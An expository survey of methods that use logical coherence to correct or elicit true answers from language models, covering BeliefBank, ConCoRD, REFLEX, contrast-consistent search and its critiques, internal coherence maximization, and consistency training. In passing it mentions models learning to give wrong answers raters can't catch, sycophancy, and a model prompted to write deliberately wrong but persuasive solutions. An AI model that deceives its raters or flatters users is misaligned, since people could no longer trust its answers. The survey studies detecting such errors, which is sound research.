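BeliefBank's links come mostly from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. Kassner and colleagues chose 121 general concepts, turned ConceptNet's entries about them into rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and removed the false ones by hand. They also added rules that nothing can belong to two neighbouring categories, such as dogs and birds, which brought the total to 2,612. A solver could satisfy most of these rules by marking everything false, so they added weaker rules in the opposite direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …".

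BeliefBank treats its rules as soft constraints, and its solver minimises the total weight of violated rules and overruled answers. An answer's weight is the model's confidence multiplied by a constant. Confidence in the more likely of two options lies between 0.5 and 1, so two answers at 0.55 outweigh one at 0.9999. If the weights were log-odds instead, it would take 46 answers at 0.55. BeliefBank can therefore easily overturn a confident answer, whether it is wrong or right.

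The test used 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For instance, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. The method is well suited to such errors because a false "yes" often breaks a rule that two categories exclude each other. Macaw also classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with several other answers, including that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

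Kassner and colleagues asked the questions in ten batches and ran the solver after each. Their results are good evidence that correction depends on the amount of support. After the first batch, the solver's answers were 98.2% consistent, but F1 was only 3 points higher than without the solver. After the tenth, consistency was slightly lower, at 96.0%, but the gain in F1 had grown to 16.5 points. A few answers can be made consistent in many ways, most of them wrong, and each further answer rules some of those out.

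A few corrections from outside the web also helped. When a person corrected the wrong answers left after the first batch (six on average), final F1 and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

The solver could also change a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because of Macaw's other answers, such as that rats catch mice and have tails. Each of these answers weakly supported "cat", and together they outweighed a strong rule that a rat is not a feline. The calculation was the same as in the peahen example, but the links between the answers were bad.

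The reported gain in accuracy is probably somewhat too large. The researchers labelled by hand only the statements that implied others, then used the rules to derive the remaining labels. Where a rule has an exception, the derived label and the solver's correction may be wrong in the same way, and the wrong correction would then count as a success.

Kassner and colleagues also tried a method with no solver, in which they put three of Macaw's relevant earlier answers before each new question. This alone raised F1 to 79.5% and consistency to 81.0%. For example, Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but not when the question followed its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. Wrong earlier answers could also cause new errors. Including the answer that a poodle is not a mammal changed Macaw's answer to whether a poodle is a dog from yes to no. Adding the solver to this method brought F1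 to 86.6%, less than a point above the solver alone.

### Links from the model's explanations

A rulebook covers only the subjects for which someone has written rules. Jung and colleagues avoid this limit by building a new web around each question:

1. Give the model a statement, such as "War cannot have a tie", and have it complete both "True, because …" and "False, because …".
2. Ask the model whether each explanation is true, and whether its negation is true. Stop there if the two answers are opposite.
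3. If they are not, ask for explanations of the explanation, down to a depth of two. Drop any branch that never reaches a statement the model judges consistently.
4. Use an NLI model to find pairs of statements in which one entails or contradicts the other, and make each such relation a link of weight 1.
5. Have a solver choose the truth values that satisfy the greatest total weight, which is the same as violating the least.

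The weight of an explanation E depends on how differently the model treats it and its negation:

w = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)].

If the model gives 0.9 to the explanation and 0.1 to its negation, the weight is 0.8. If it gives the negation 0.3 instead, the weight falls to 0.5. This corrects for any tendency the model has to agree with whatever it reads, which would not show up in a single confidence score.

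Only the explanations at the ends of the branches carry such weights. The model's direct answer to the original question has none, so if the model denied with 0.97 confidence that peahens lay eggs, only the explanations would determine the result. This is a drastic way to handle confident errors, and it also discards the direct answer when it is right.

Jung and colleagues' method was more accurate than resampling on these tests. A majority vote over 20 sampled explanations and answers reached 61.4% on Com2Sense, 60.8% on CSQA 2.0 and 70.5% on CREAK. Their method used at most 18 explanations per question and scored 9 to 15 points higher. They did not publish a violation rate before and after, but accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.4% on a set of CREAK questions paired with near-identical ones that have the opposite answer.

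About half of the improvement in accuracy on Com2Sense, from 58.1% to 72.5%, depended on the NLI model, which had learned about entailment from other data. When the researchers took the strength of the links from GPT-3's own probabilities instead, accuracy was 65.6%.

Enlarging the web soon stopped helping. Accuracy on Com2Sense rose from 62.4% with one explanation on each side to 72.5% with three, but was 72.1% with ten. Increasing the depth from two to three made no difference either. Jung and colleagues attribute this to explanations that drift off topic as the tree deepens and overlap more as it widens. As with the reworded question about the peahen, overlapping statements add weight without adding evidence.

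### Links from a language-inference model

Mitchell and colleagues compare the model's answers directly, with no explanations in between. A small program turns each question and its answer into a statement, and the NLI model labels pairs of statements as entailing, contradicting, equivalent or unrelated. The researchers discard labels below a confidence threshold.

ConCoRD searches for the set of answers with the largest product of scores. An accepted answer contributes its odds, p / (1 − p), and a violated link contributes 1 − q, where q is the NLI model's confidence in the link. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that a MaxSAT solver can optimize. Each answer's weight is its log-odds, and the penalty for violating a link is −ln(1 − q). Another setting adjusts the balance between answers and links.

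Now suppose the links in the peahen calculation are soft, meaning the solver can violate them for a penalty. If the NLI model is 90% confident in each link, and answers and links count equally, the penalty for violating one link is 2.30. With one supporting answer, the solver leaves the contradiction in place, because 2.30 is less than the penalty for rejecting the correct answer (2.94) or reversing the wrong one (3.48). With two supporting answers, the penalty for violating both links would be 4.61, so the solver reverses the wrong answer, as before. Soft links therefore prevent the bad correction in the first case and still allow the good one in the second, but they leave some contradictions unresolved.

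ConCoRD was also more accurate with the NLI model's links than with BeliefBank's rules, though slightly less consistent. With the rules, Macaw-Large reached an F1 of 86.2% and a consistency of 93.4%. With the NLI links, F1 was 91.4% and consistency was 92.0%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations for each case may work better than rigidly following rules written in advance. A rule such as "dogs have tails" has exceptions, so enforcing it more strictly can produce more mistakes.

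The more useful type of link depended on the model. For Macaw-Large, using contradictions alone raised F1 from 83.1% to 89.2%, while using entailments alone lowered it slightly to 82.7%. For the larger Macaw-3B, entailments alone worked better, with an F1 of 91.7% compared with 86.5% for contradictions alone.

Entailment links create a bias toward rejecting statements with many consequences, even when those statements are true. If a true statement entails twenty others, there are twenty chances that the model wrongly rejects a consequence and creates a conflict. Rejecting the original statement satisfies all twenty links, even if the model accepts nineteen of the consequences. To correct this bias, Mitchell and colleagues added a bonus for links in which both statements are true, which consistently improved results.

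ConCoRD can also correct answers that are not yes or no, by choosing among several candidates. In one example, a model's most likely answer to both "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi. The NLI model detects that these conflict, and the solver switches the first answer to the model's next candidate, Kabul. On related questions about the same picture, the method raised the accuracy of the image model LXMERT from 65.6% to 70.6% and of ViLT from 78.4% to 80.4%. The correct answer was among LXMERT's top two candidates 82.4% of the time, so the solver, which can only choose between those candidates, could not have exceeded that accuracy.

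All of ConCoRD's NLI links join two statements, so it would miss the contradiction between the composer's birth year, death year and age. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) outlines an extension in which a model rates triples as well as pairs. According to the paper, this does not yet suit practical solvers, because the usual ways of rewriting formulas as clauses distort the weights. For example, "if A, then B and C" becomes two clauses, and a solver that gives each clause the full weight will apply the penalty twice when A is true and B and C are both false.

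### Links that the model also judges

REFLEX can use links with several premises. Its model, Entailer, starts from each possible answer to a multiple-choice question and generates statements that together would entail it, then repeats the process for those statements. Entailer also judges whether each statement is true and whether each entailment holds. The system adds the negation of every statement, with a link that exactly one of the pair should be true, and requires at least one of the answer options to be true. The resulting graphs average over 350 nodes per question. Statements and entailments both have weights based on Entailer's confidence, and the solver minimises the total weight of those it overrules.

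In an example similar to the peahen case, Entailer labeled the statement "heating ice will leave a puddle" false. But it labeled true the statements that heating ice melts it and that melting results in a puddle, and it also labeled true that these two together entail the statement it had rejected. It labeled "heating ice will *not* leave a puddle" false as well. The repair with the lowest penalty was to change the original label to true, which gave the correct answer.

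The same arithmetic produced an error about river deltas. Entailer correctly rated as false the statement that a river delta can always provide fresh water. But it gave high confidence to the statements that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the correct answer.

Across the three tests, repairs like these nearly cancelled out. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy changed by the equivalent of about two more correct answers out of 339, five more out of 500, and two fewer out of 784. Kassner and colleagues present this as improved consistency without harm to accuracy. They also value the repaired web as an explanation of each answer, which a user can read and dispute. But the accuracy results are disappointing for someone who wants to catch confident errors. In a sample of 50 questions that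 REFLEX got wrong, about 30% involved false beliefs that REFLEX kept because the model's confidence was high or the evidence against them was weak or missing. In about another 30%, a rule needed for the correct answer was missing.

Accuracy rose a lot in the earlier systems but hardly at all here. The reason is uncertain because the models, tests and links all differ, but part of it may be that the baseline here was harder to beat. Entailer alone already chose the option with the highest confidence, which settles any conflict between options before the solver starts.

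Whether the rules and links are independent of the model probably matters too. In REFLEX, one model supplies the answers, the supporting statements and the rules, so a single misconception can affect all three. BeliefBank's rules and ConCoRD's links came from outside the model under test, as did the NLI links behind about half of the gain from maieutic prompting on Com2Sense. Outside links may add knowledge that the model lacks, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model's own answers contained enough information to correct one another.

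All four systems also depend on outside information, because the researchers chose weights or other settings using questions with known answers. BeliefBank used 1,072 labelled facts for this. REFLEX has nine settings, some of which rescale Entailer's confidence because the raw scores cluster near 0 and 1. A tester without an answer key would have to use settings tuned on a subject that has one. This worked for consistency in REFLEX, which the researchers tuned on EntailmentBank alone. Consistency rose just as much on the other two tests.

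### Repair in newer models

Later work has applied similar repairs to larger models. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked twelve models to compare things in pairs, such as which of two places is further north. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no ordering can satisfy all three answers. Their repair finds an overall order that agrees with most of the answers and reverses the comparisons that conflict with it. It gives every answer equal weight, regardless of the model's confidence.

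For US states, GPT-4o's repaired answers gave a map that broadly resembled the real one. The repaired answers of the much smaller Qwen2-7B were just as coherent, but they placed the states almost at random. The repair reversed about 1% of GPT-4o's east–west comparisons and 2% of its north–south ones, against about 74% and 21% for Qwen2-7B. The data contained 51 places, so any comparison between two of them could be tested using the other 49. Qwen2-7B therefore had plenty of related answers, but too few of them were right. Lin and colleagues conclude that such methods can recover the truth when errors are sparse.

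A more elaborate repair comes from Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They gave models short "case files" containing facts and rules, for instance about a meeting schedule, with about five related questions on each. The model had to say whether the file entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it unknown. After each answer the system works as follows:

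1. The model translates its answer into a logical formula.
2. A solver checks whether the formula is compatible with the case file and all earlier answers.
3. If it is not, the solver identifies a group of answers that cannot all stand, much as He and colleagues' search procedure did for conflicting claims.
4. The model sees this group and proposes a revision, with up to two attempts.
5. If both fail, the new answer becomes "unknown".

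The system prefers the revision that withdraws the fewest earlier answers, regardless of confidence, so it is not weighted MaxSAT. This preference makes the order of the questions matter. If a model first answered that a peahen does not lay eggs and then that she is a female bird, the system would try to revise the second answer first, even though that answer is correct.

The main result is for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Set consistency is the share of question sets in which all the answers are compatible with one another and with the case file. Chain of thought means the model reasons in writing before it answers.

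| Method | Accuracy on single questions | Set consistency | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chain of thought | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

Repair raised set consistency from 0.56 to 0.94 and accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85. But chain of thought alone raised accuracy to 0.84, and a majority vote raised it to 0.86. For the other four models that Salla and colleagues tested in full, repair was also one point above chain of thought and one point below the vote. The system uses the model's written reasoning to translate its answers, so chain of thought may be the fairer baseline, and a one-point gain over it is too small to mean much. In the paper's second table, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and its set consistency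 from 0.62 to 0.97, and the paper does not explain the difference between the tables. In both, consistency improves far more than accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) likewise describes a repair for probability forecasts that improves consistency without sacrificing accuracy.

Salla and colleagues found that the share of "unknown" answers stayed within about a percentage point of its original level, so the model did not become more consistent just by answering "unknown" more often, which would have avoided contradictions.

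The task also differs from the composer and peahen examples because the case file is true by stipulation, so an answer that contradicts it is wrong without any vote among the other answers. The experiment therefore tests whether a solver can repair faulty reasoning from known facts. It does not show whether a model's knowledge of the world contains enough correct answers to expose a false one.

The check still misses a common kind of mistake. If a file establishes only that Ann or Bob chaired a meeting, the correct response to "Ann chaired it" is "unknown". A model that answers "entailed" is wrong, but the solver accepts the answer because nothing in the file contradicts the claim that Ann was the chair.

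The results for DeepSeek-R1 give a rough idea of how many errors survive in this way. After repair, 15% of its answers were wrong and 6% of the question sets were inconsistent. If the sets are of similar size, the inconsistent ones contain about 6% of all answers and can account for at most 6 of the 15 percentage points, so at least three-fifths of the remaining wrong answers were in sets that passed every check.

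## The case that coherence can elicit true answers

The repairs described so far start from a model's answers and change only some of them. A bolder approach is to set those answers aside and search for the set of answers that fits together best, in the hope that it is the true one.

The argument assumes that true answers satisfy every link, and that a model trained on enough text already represents what is true, even where its output is wrong, because this helps it predict text. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If negation is the only link, all of the roughly 10³⁰ ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions are coherent, and only one of them is entirely true. Coherence can identify that one only if something about the model distinguishes it from the rest.

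### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They worried that training can teach a model to output falsehoods. A model that imitates people picks up their misconceptions, and a model that human raters reward may learn to give wrong answers that the raters can't catch. The activations might still distinguish true from false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

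1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. Training minimises a loss averaged over all the pairs.

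If the probe gives p₊ to the "Yes" text and p₋ to the "No" text, the loss for that pair is

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises violations of the negation link, and the second penalises a lack of confidence. Each term alone has a useless solution, as the second and third rows of this table show.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
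| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are opposite answers with the same perfect loss, so a probe that is wrong about everything can score as well as one that is right about everything. Burns and colleagues resolved this by using whichever reading was more accurate on each test set, which takes one bit of information from the answer key. They also describe how conjunctions could identify the correct reading without the key. Suppose "cats are mammals" is true and "cats lay eggs" is false, so "cats are mammals and lay eggs" is false too. Reversing all three verdicts makes the conjunction true while "cats are mammals" is false. That is impossible, so a web that includes conjunctions can rule out a mistake that negation alone allows.

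The tests covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for bias towards one label) and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct labels. These averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the test datasets. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews did about as well on the other datasets as probes trained on those datasets, so it had not simply learned to detect positive sentiment.

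The most relevant result for confident errors comes from misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the UnifiedQA model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that activations can encode a right answer when the output is wrong. The result is weaker evidence about misconceptions, because correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the prefix may simply have disrupted UnifiedQA's answers. The misleading prompts mostly didn't lower the other models' accuracy.

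Another result casts doubt on whether coherence was responsible. Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency term. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most. This method reached 70.1%, about a point below contrast-consistent search. The researchers read this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations, and therefore easy to find. If so, the method should fail whenever something else is more prominent.

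### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) begins with a one-line proof that a probe can minimise the loss without detecting truth. The probe can track any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter z. If the feature is present, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text, and if it is absent, the probe does the reverse. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every pair, so a detector of the letter z scores as well on this loss as a detector of truth.

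Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Any probe can be converted to give any chosen set of answers with the same loss. Wherever an answer needs to change, the conversion replaces both probabilities with one minus themselves. The loss stays the same only if its confidence term is slightly corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike.

The theorems establish that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The unsupervised methods' accuracy in predicting whether a review was positive fell to chance (50%). Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead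 predicted with 100% accuracy which word the prompt ended with. Whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values.

Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the second experiment used a more natural prompt. It described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion. In the third experiment, the prompt didn't state her opinion on the question itself, but its examples indicated that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then reproduced her wrong answers on companies while doing well on other topics. PCA mostly identified the correct topic.

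The probes may not have been tracking what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe in the second experiment might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Either way, the probe satisfied the consistency objective without tracking the truth. Probes trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right answer, but the unsupervised methods didn't find it.

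One reply is to add links beyond negation. A banana detector satisfies negation, but it would soon break the implications and sums of an entailment web, because the words were assigned at random. Farquhar and colleagues accept that better methods could avoid such trivial distractions, but they expect a harder problem with the beliefs of other people, which a model has to represent to predict what those people write. A political group's beliefs may satisfy most of the links that the truth satisfies. Burns had argued that only a few such sets of beliefs would exist, so one could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many. Neither side had counted them, but the internet contains many political groups, superstitions and famous people whose views are worth predicting.

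### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a different answer to the problem. Burns was among them. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels rather than for a direction in the activations. Given a set of claims to mark true or false, it looks for the labelling with the highest score

U = α × mutual predictability − contradictions,

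where α sets the balance between the two parts. To measure mutual predictability, the method hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled claims as examples, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the results. The score is high when the labels all seem to follow from one idea that the model recognises.

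A model might have to label four claims about harmlessness as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires only that the two claims in each pair get opposite labels, which leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours the one that marks both honesty and correct code as more harmless, because a model given one of those labels will predict the other.

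There are far too many labellings to score them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, with a strong preference for unlabelled claims that have links to labelled ones. It can also revisit a claim that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
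4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way to label the two claims involved and keep the best.
5. Accept the change if the score rises. If the score falls, accept it only with a probability that shrinks as the drop gets larger and the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor starting labels. With the settings Wen and colleagues used, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

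They then trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, on the labels it had produced. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on new examples. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to school maths problems. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, and in the last task, which of two blog posts a man wrote.

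| Source of labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | – | 80.5 |
| Crowdsourced human labels | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Internal coherence maximization | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Contrast-consistent search (probe only) | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 | – |

Wen and colleagues say they were suspicious of these striking results at first. They reran the search on files with the labels removed, and one of the researchers replicated the findings with separate code. The TruthfulQA figure matters most here, because that dataset consists of questions that people, and models that imitate people, often answer confidently but wrongly. Without examples, the same model scored about 60%.

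The blog task also shows that coherent answers can often be wrong. Five human annotators never contradicted themselves about which post a man had written, but only 60% of their answers were right.

Wen and colleagues also used a larger-scale version of the method to train a reward model, which then scored responses during the training of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about the same overall as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the comparison measures agreement with that model's standards rather than truth. In a direct test of the Sonnet reward models, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average.

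Logical links explain only part of this success. The links were simple: two different answers to a question can't both be true, and if A is better than B, then B isn't better than A. The first doesn't hold for all of TruthfulQA, where some questions, such as which cities get less rain than Boston, have several right answers. When Wen and colleagues removed the links, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always collapsed and gave every claim the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability, the model's sense of which answers belong together, is the most important part of the score and that logical consistency mainly prevents such collapses.

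Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues, but it is only a partial answer. A labelling based on "Banana" and "Shed" is also mutually predictable, because a model that sees enough examples can work out the rule. The search favours truth because it starts from a question about truth and a few noisy labels, and the model's best guesses from there tend towards truth if it has a clear concept of it. In another test, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. Labels that followed this rule would have been perfectly coherent, but the search did no better than chance, because nothing in the question indicated that mentioning the sun mattered.

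Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model. In their example, a person is most likely to put mustard on a burger (35%) and to dip fries in ketchup (35%), but the probability of both together is 17.5%. Mayonnaise is less likely for each food (30%), but people who use it for one always use it for the other, so the joint probability is also 30%. Maximising coherence therefore selects mayonnaise for both foods, although answering each question separately would give mustard and ketchup.

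The paper's main theorem implies that, among a broad family of methods that prefer simple patterns, coherence gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the true answers. In a related result, the guarantee is stronger when the model assigns a higher joint probability to the true answers. This makes the second premise precise but doesn't show that real models satisfy it. The proofs also assume that some labelled examples are available and that the order in which a model sees examples makes no difference. The paper gives a heuristic argument for its conjecture that coherence alone can replace the labels.

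The accompanying experiments are preliminary, but one bears directly on convincing errors. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but persuasive ones for groups of about five related maths problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to check the maths, then scored them. It gave higher probabilities to the wrong solutions when it judged them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher when Qiu and colleagues measured how much the solutions in each group helped to predict one another. GPT-5 made these errors on instruction, however, and the method may do worse on its unprompted ones, as ChatGPT did when Cohen and colleagues had it examine itself.

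In another experiment, a search for coherent answers raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school maths problems from 24.9% to 35.6% in the best of four settings. Accuracy peaked at 45.9% on average during the runs but finished well below that. More searching therefore didn't always improve accuracy, and a tester without an answer key wouldn't have known when to stop.

### Harder conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy. Truth is the most prominent feature in these benchmarks, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. A task that humans can't check may have none of these properties. The researchers built datasets that lack them and tested contrast-consistent search, PCA and several other methods on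 Llama 3.1 models.

The closest method they tested to internal coherence maximization was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, uses them in the prompt for another round of labeling, and repeats. Earlier work had found it about as accurate as internal coherence maximization, with much less compute. But it doesn't penalize contradictions, so these results apply only indirectly to Wen and colleagues' method.

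The first challenge is that the data can contain a prominent feature other than truth. Canavan and colleagues asked which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer in one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Part of the first drop may be reasonable, since a professor's word is normally some evidence. That reason doesn't apply to the results on LIAR, a dataset of political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On a third dataset, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, and most methods detected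 whether it was toxic at least as well. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on that test, but it failed on LIAR.

The second challenge is unbalanced training data. Someone who wants to find malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspect than a random safe one, where chance is 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled examples of an easy, unrelated task reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On maths solutions, contrast-consistent search did significantly worse when every training example was right but, to the researchers'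 surprise, did as well or better when every example was wrong.

For the third challenge, they mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score the maths solutions near true or false and the value judgments in between. Their measure of this is near 100% if the value judgments all score in the middle, and 50% if both kinds of claim get the same spread of scores. Every method that worked without labels for the task itself scored below 60%, which means the methods were about as confident about the value judgments as about the maths. This is a serious fault in a method meant to expose confident errors, because it adds new ones.

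Canavan and colleagues tested two possible improvements. The first combined unsupervised training on the hard task with labelled examples from an easier one, to exclude irrelevant features. The second combined many different probes, in case truth was among the features they found. On LIAR, only some combinations of PCA probes favoured factual accuracy over political leaning when accuracy was the target. Neither approach worked reliably across the datasets.

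The researchers also had some help that a real user would lack. As in earlier work, they used the answer key to decide which end of some probes counted as "true", and they chose which layer of the model to read by its performance on ordinary maths problems. In real use, the method would give no sign of a failure of this kind, because it would still return confident, coherent labels.

The critics have therefore shown that negation and mutual predictability can select something other than truth, in both realistic data and contrived prompts. They haven't shown that a large entailment web would do the same. Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated consistency properties among the ideas they didn't test. An entailment web is a promising way to tell truth from a political leaning, since a false left-wing claim will often have consequences that are neither left-wing nor plausible. The objection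 about other people's beliefs is harder to answer by adding links, because people usually accept many of the consequences of their beliefs.

### Training a model to be coherent

Coherence can also serve as a training objective, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should use it as one. Ordinary training scores each response separately, but many faults appear only when one compares responses. A sycophantic model, which tells users what they want to hear, may give two people answers that look reasonable but contradict each other. Pres and colleagues use "self-consistency" to mean agreement of any required kind across inputs, which is a third meaning of the term.

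Their basic rule is the P-and-Q condition of Fluri and colleagues under other letters. A function φ is 0 when the model's outputs satisfy it and −1 when they don't. Training then maximises

L + λ × (average φ),

where L measures performance on ordinary training data and λ sets how much consistency counts. L has to stay in the formula, because a model can avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says nothing useful. The collapse on Alpaca, where every claim got the same label, was a similar failure.

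Pres and colleagues illustrate factual consistency with a model that has just learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and should then reject claims that contradict this. Their formal rule requires opposite verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. This works when training has already fixed one statement as true, but in general both statements can be false. For the composer who died in 1881, "she died in 1871" and "she died in 1875" are contradictory and both false, but a model trained on the rule as written would be penalized for saying so. A sound rule would forbid only judging both statements true. The Meiji claim is itself false, since four emperors have followed him, and the objective would spread its consequences through the model as readily as those of a true claim.

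*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* describes a narrower kind of training, which samples several answers to each new problem and trains the model to prefer the ones that recur. On the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, it worked nearly as well as training with correct answers. But it rewards agreement between samples, so it would reinforce an error the model makes consistently. Training on links between different questions might discourage such an error, if the model's related answers are right.

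Pres and colleagues don't claim that models should be perfectly consistent, and they leave open when the training would make a model more reliable and when it would make the model rigid. They also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models built to study the problem. If a model already tends to agree with its users, making its behaviour more uniform can strengthen that tendency.

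## The case that coherent answers can still be false

Philosophers were arguing about whether coherence is a sign of truth long before anyone tried the idea on a language model. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, many of them think that coherence indicates truth, though they don't usually think that truth consists in coherence.

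The standard objection is that many sets of beliefs are each coherent but incompatible with one another, so at most one of them can be entirely true. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, notes that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality and is still usually untrue. The composer's second set of answers, in which she dies in 1871 at 51, is also coherent but false.

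Olsson concludes that coherence can indicate truth only under some further condition. One such condition is that the claims should be ones somebody actually believes, which excludes the claims in a novel. This condition is awkward to apply to language models, because training on text connects their answers to fiction, rumour and popular mistakes as well as to facts.

### Agreeing witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed a different condition in 1946. As Olsson summarises it, coherence can amplify existing credibility but cannot create it from nothing. For example, two witnesses to a robbery name the same suspect. Each names the right suspect with probability 0.7, they have not spoken to each other, and the suspects were equally likely beforehand.

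With two suspects, both witnesses are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and then they must agree, because there is only one innocent person to name. When they agree, their answer is right with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

Suppose there are ten suspects and errors are spread evenly over the nine innocent ones. Each witness names a particular innocent person with probability 0.3 / 9, or about 0.033. The chance that both name the same innocent person is 9 × 0.033², or 0.01. The agreed answer is now right with probability 0.49 / 0.50 = 0.98. The table adds some less favourable cases.

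| Witnesses | Chance that the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| Ten suspects, independent, errors scattered | 0.98 |
| Ten suspects, independent, every error falls on the same innocent person | 0.84 |
| Two suspects, independent | 0.84 |
| Ten suspects, errors scattered, but one witness copies the other half the time | 0.79 |
| One witness always copies the other | 0.70 |
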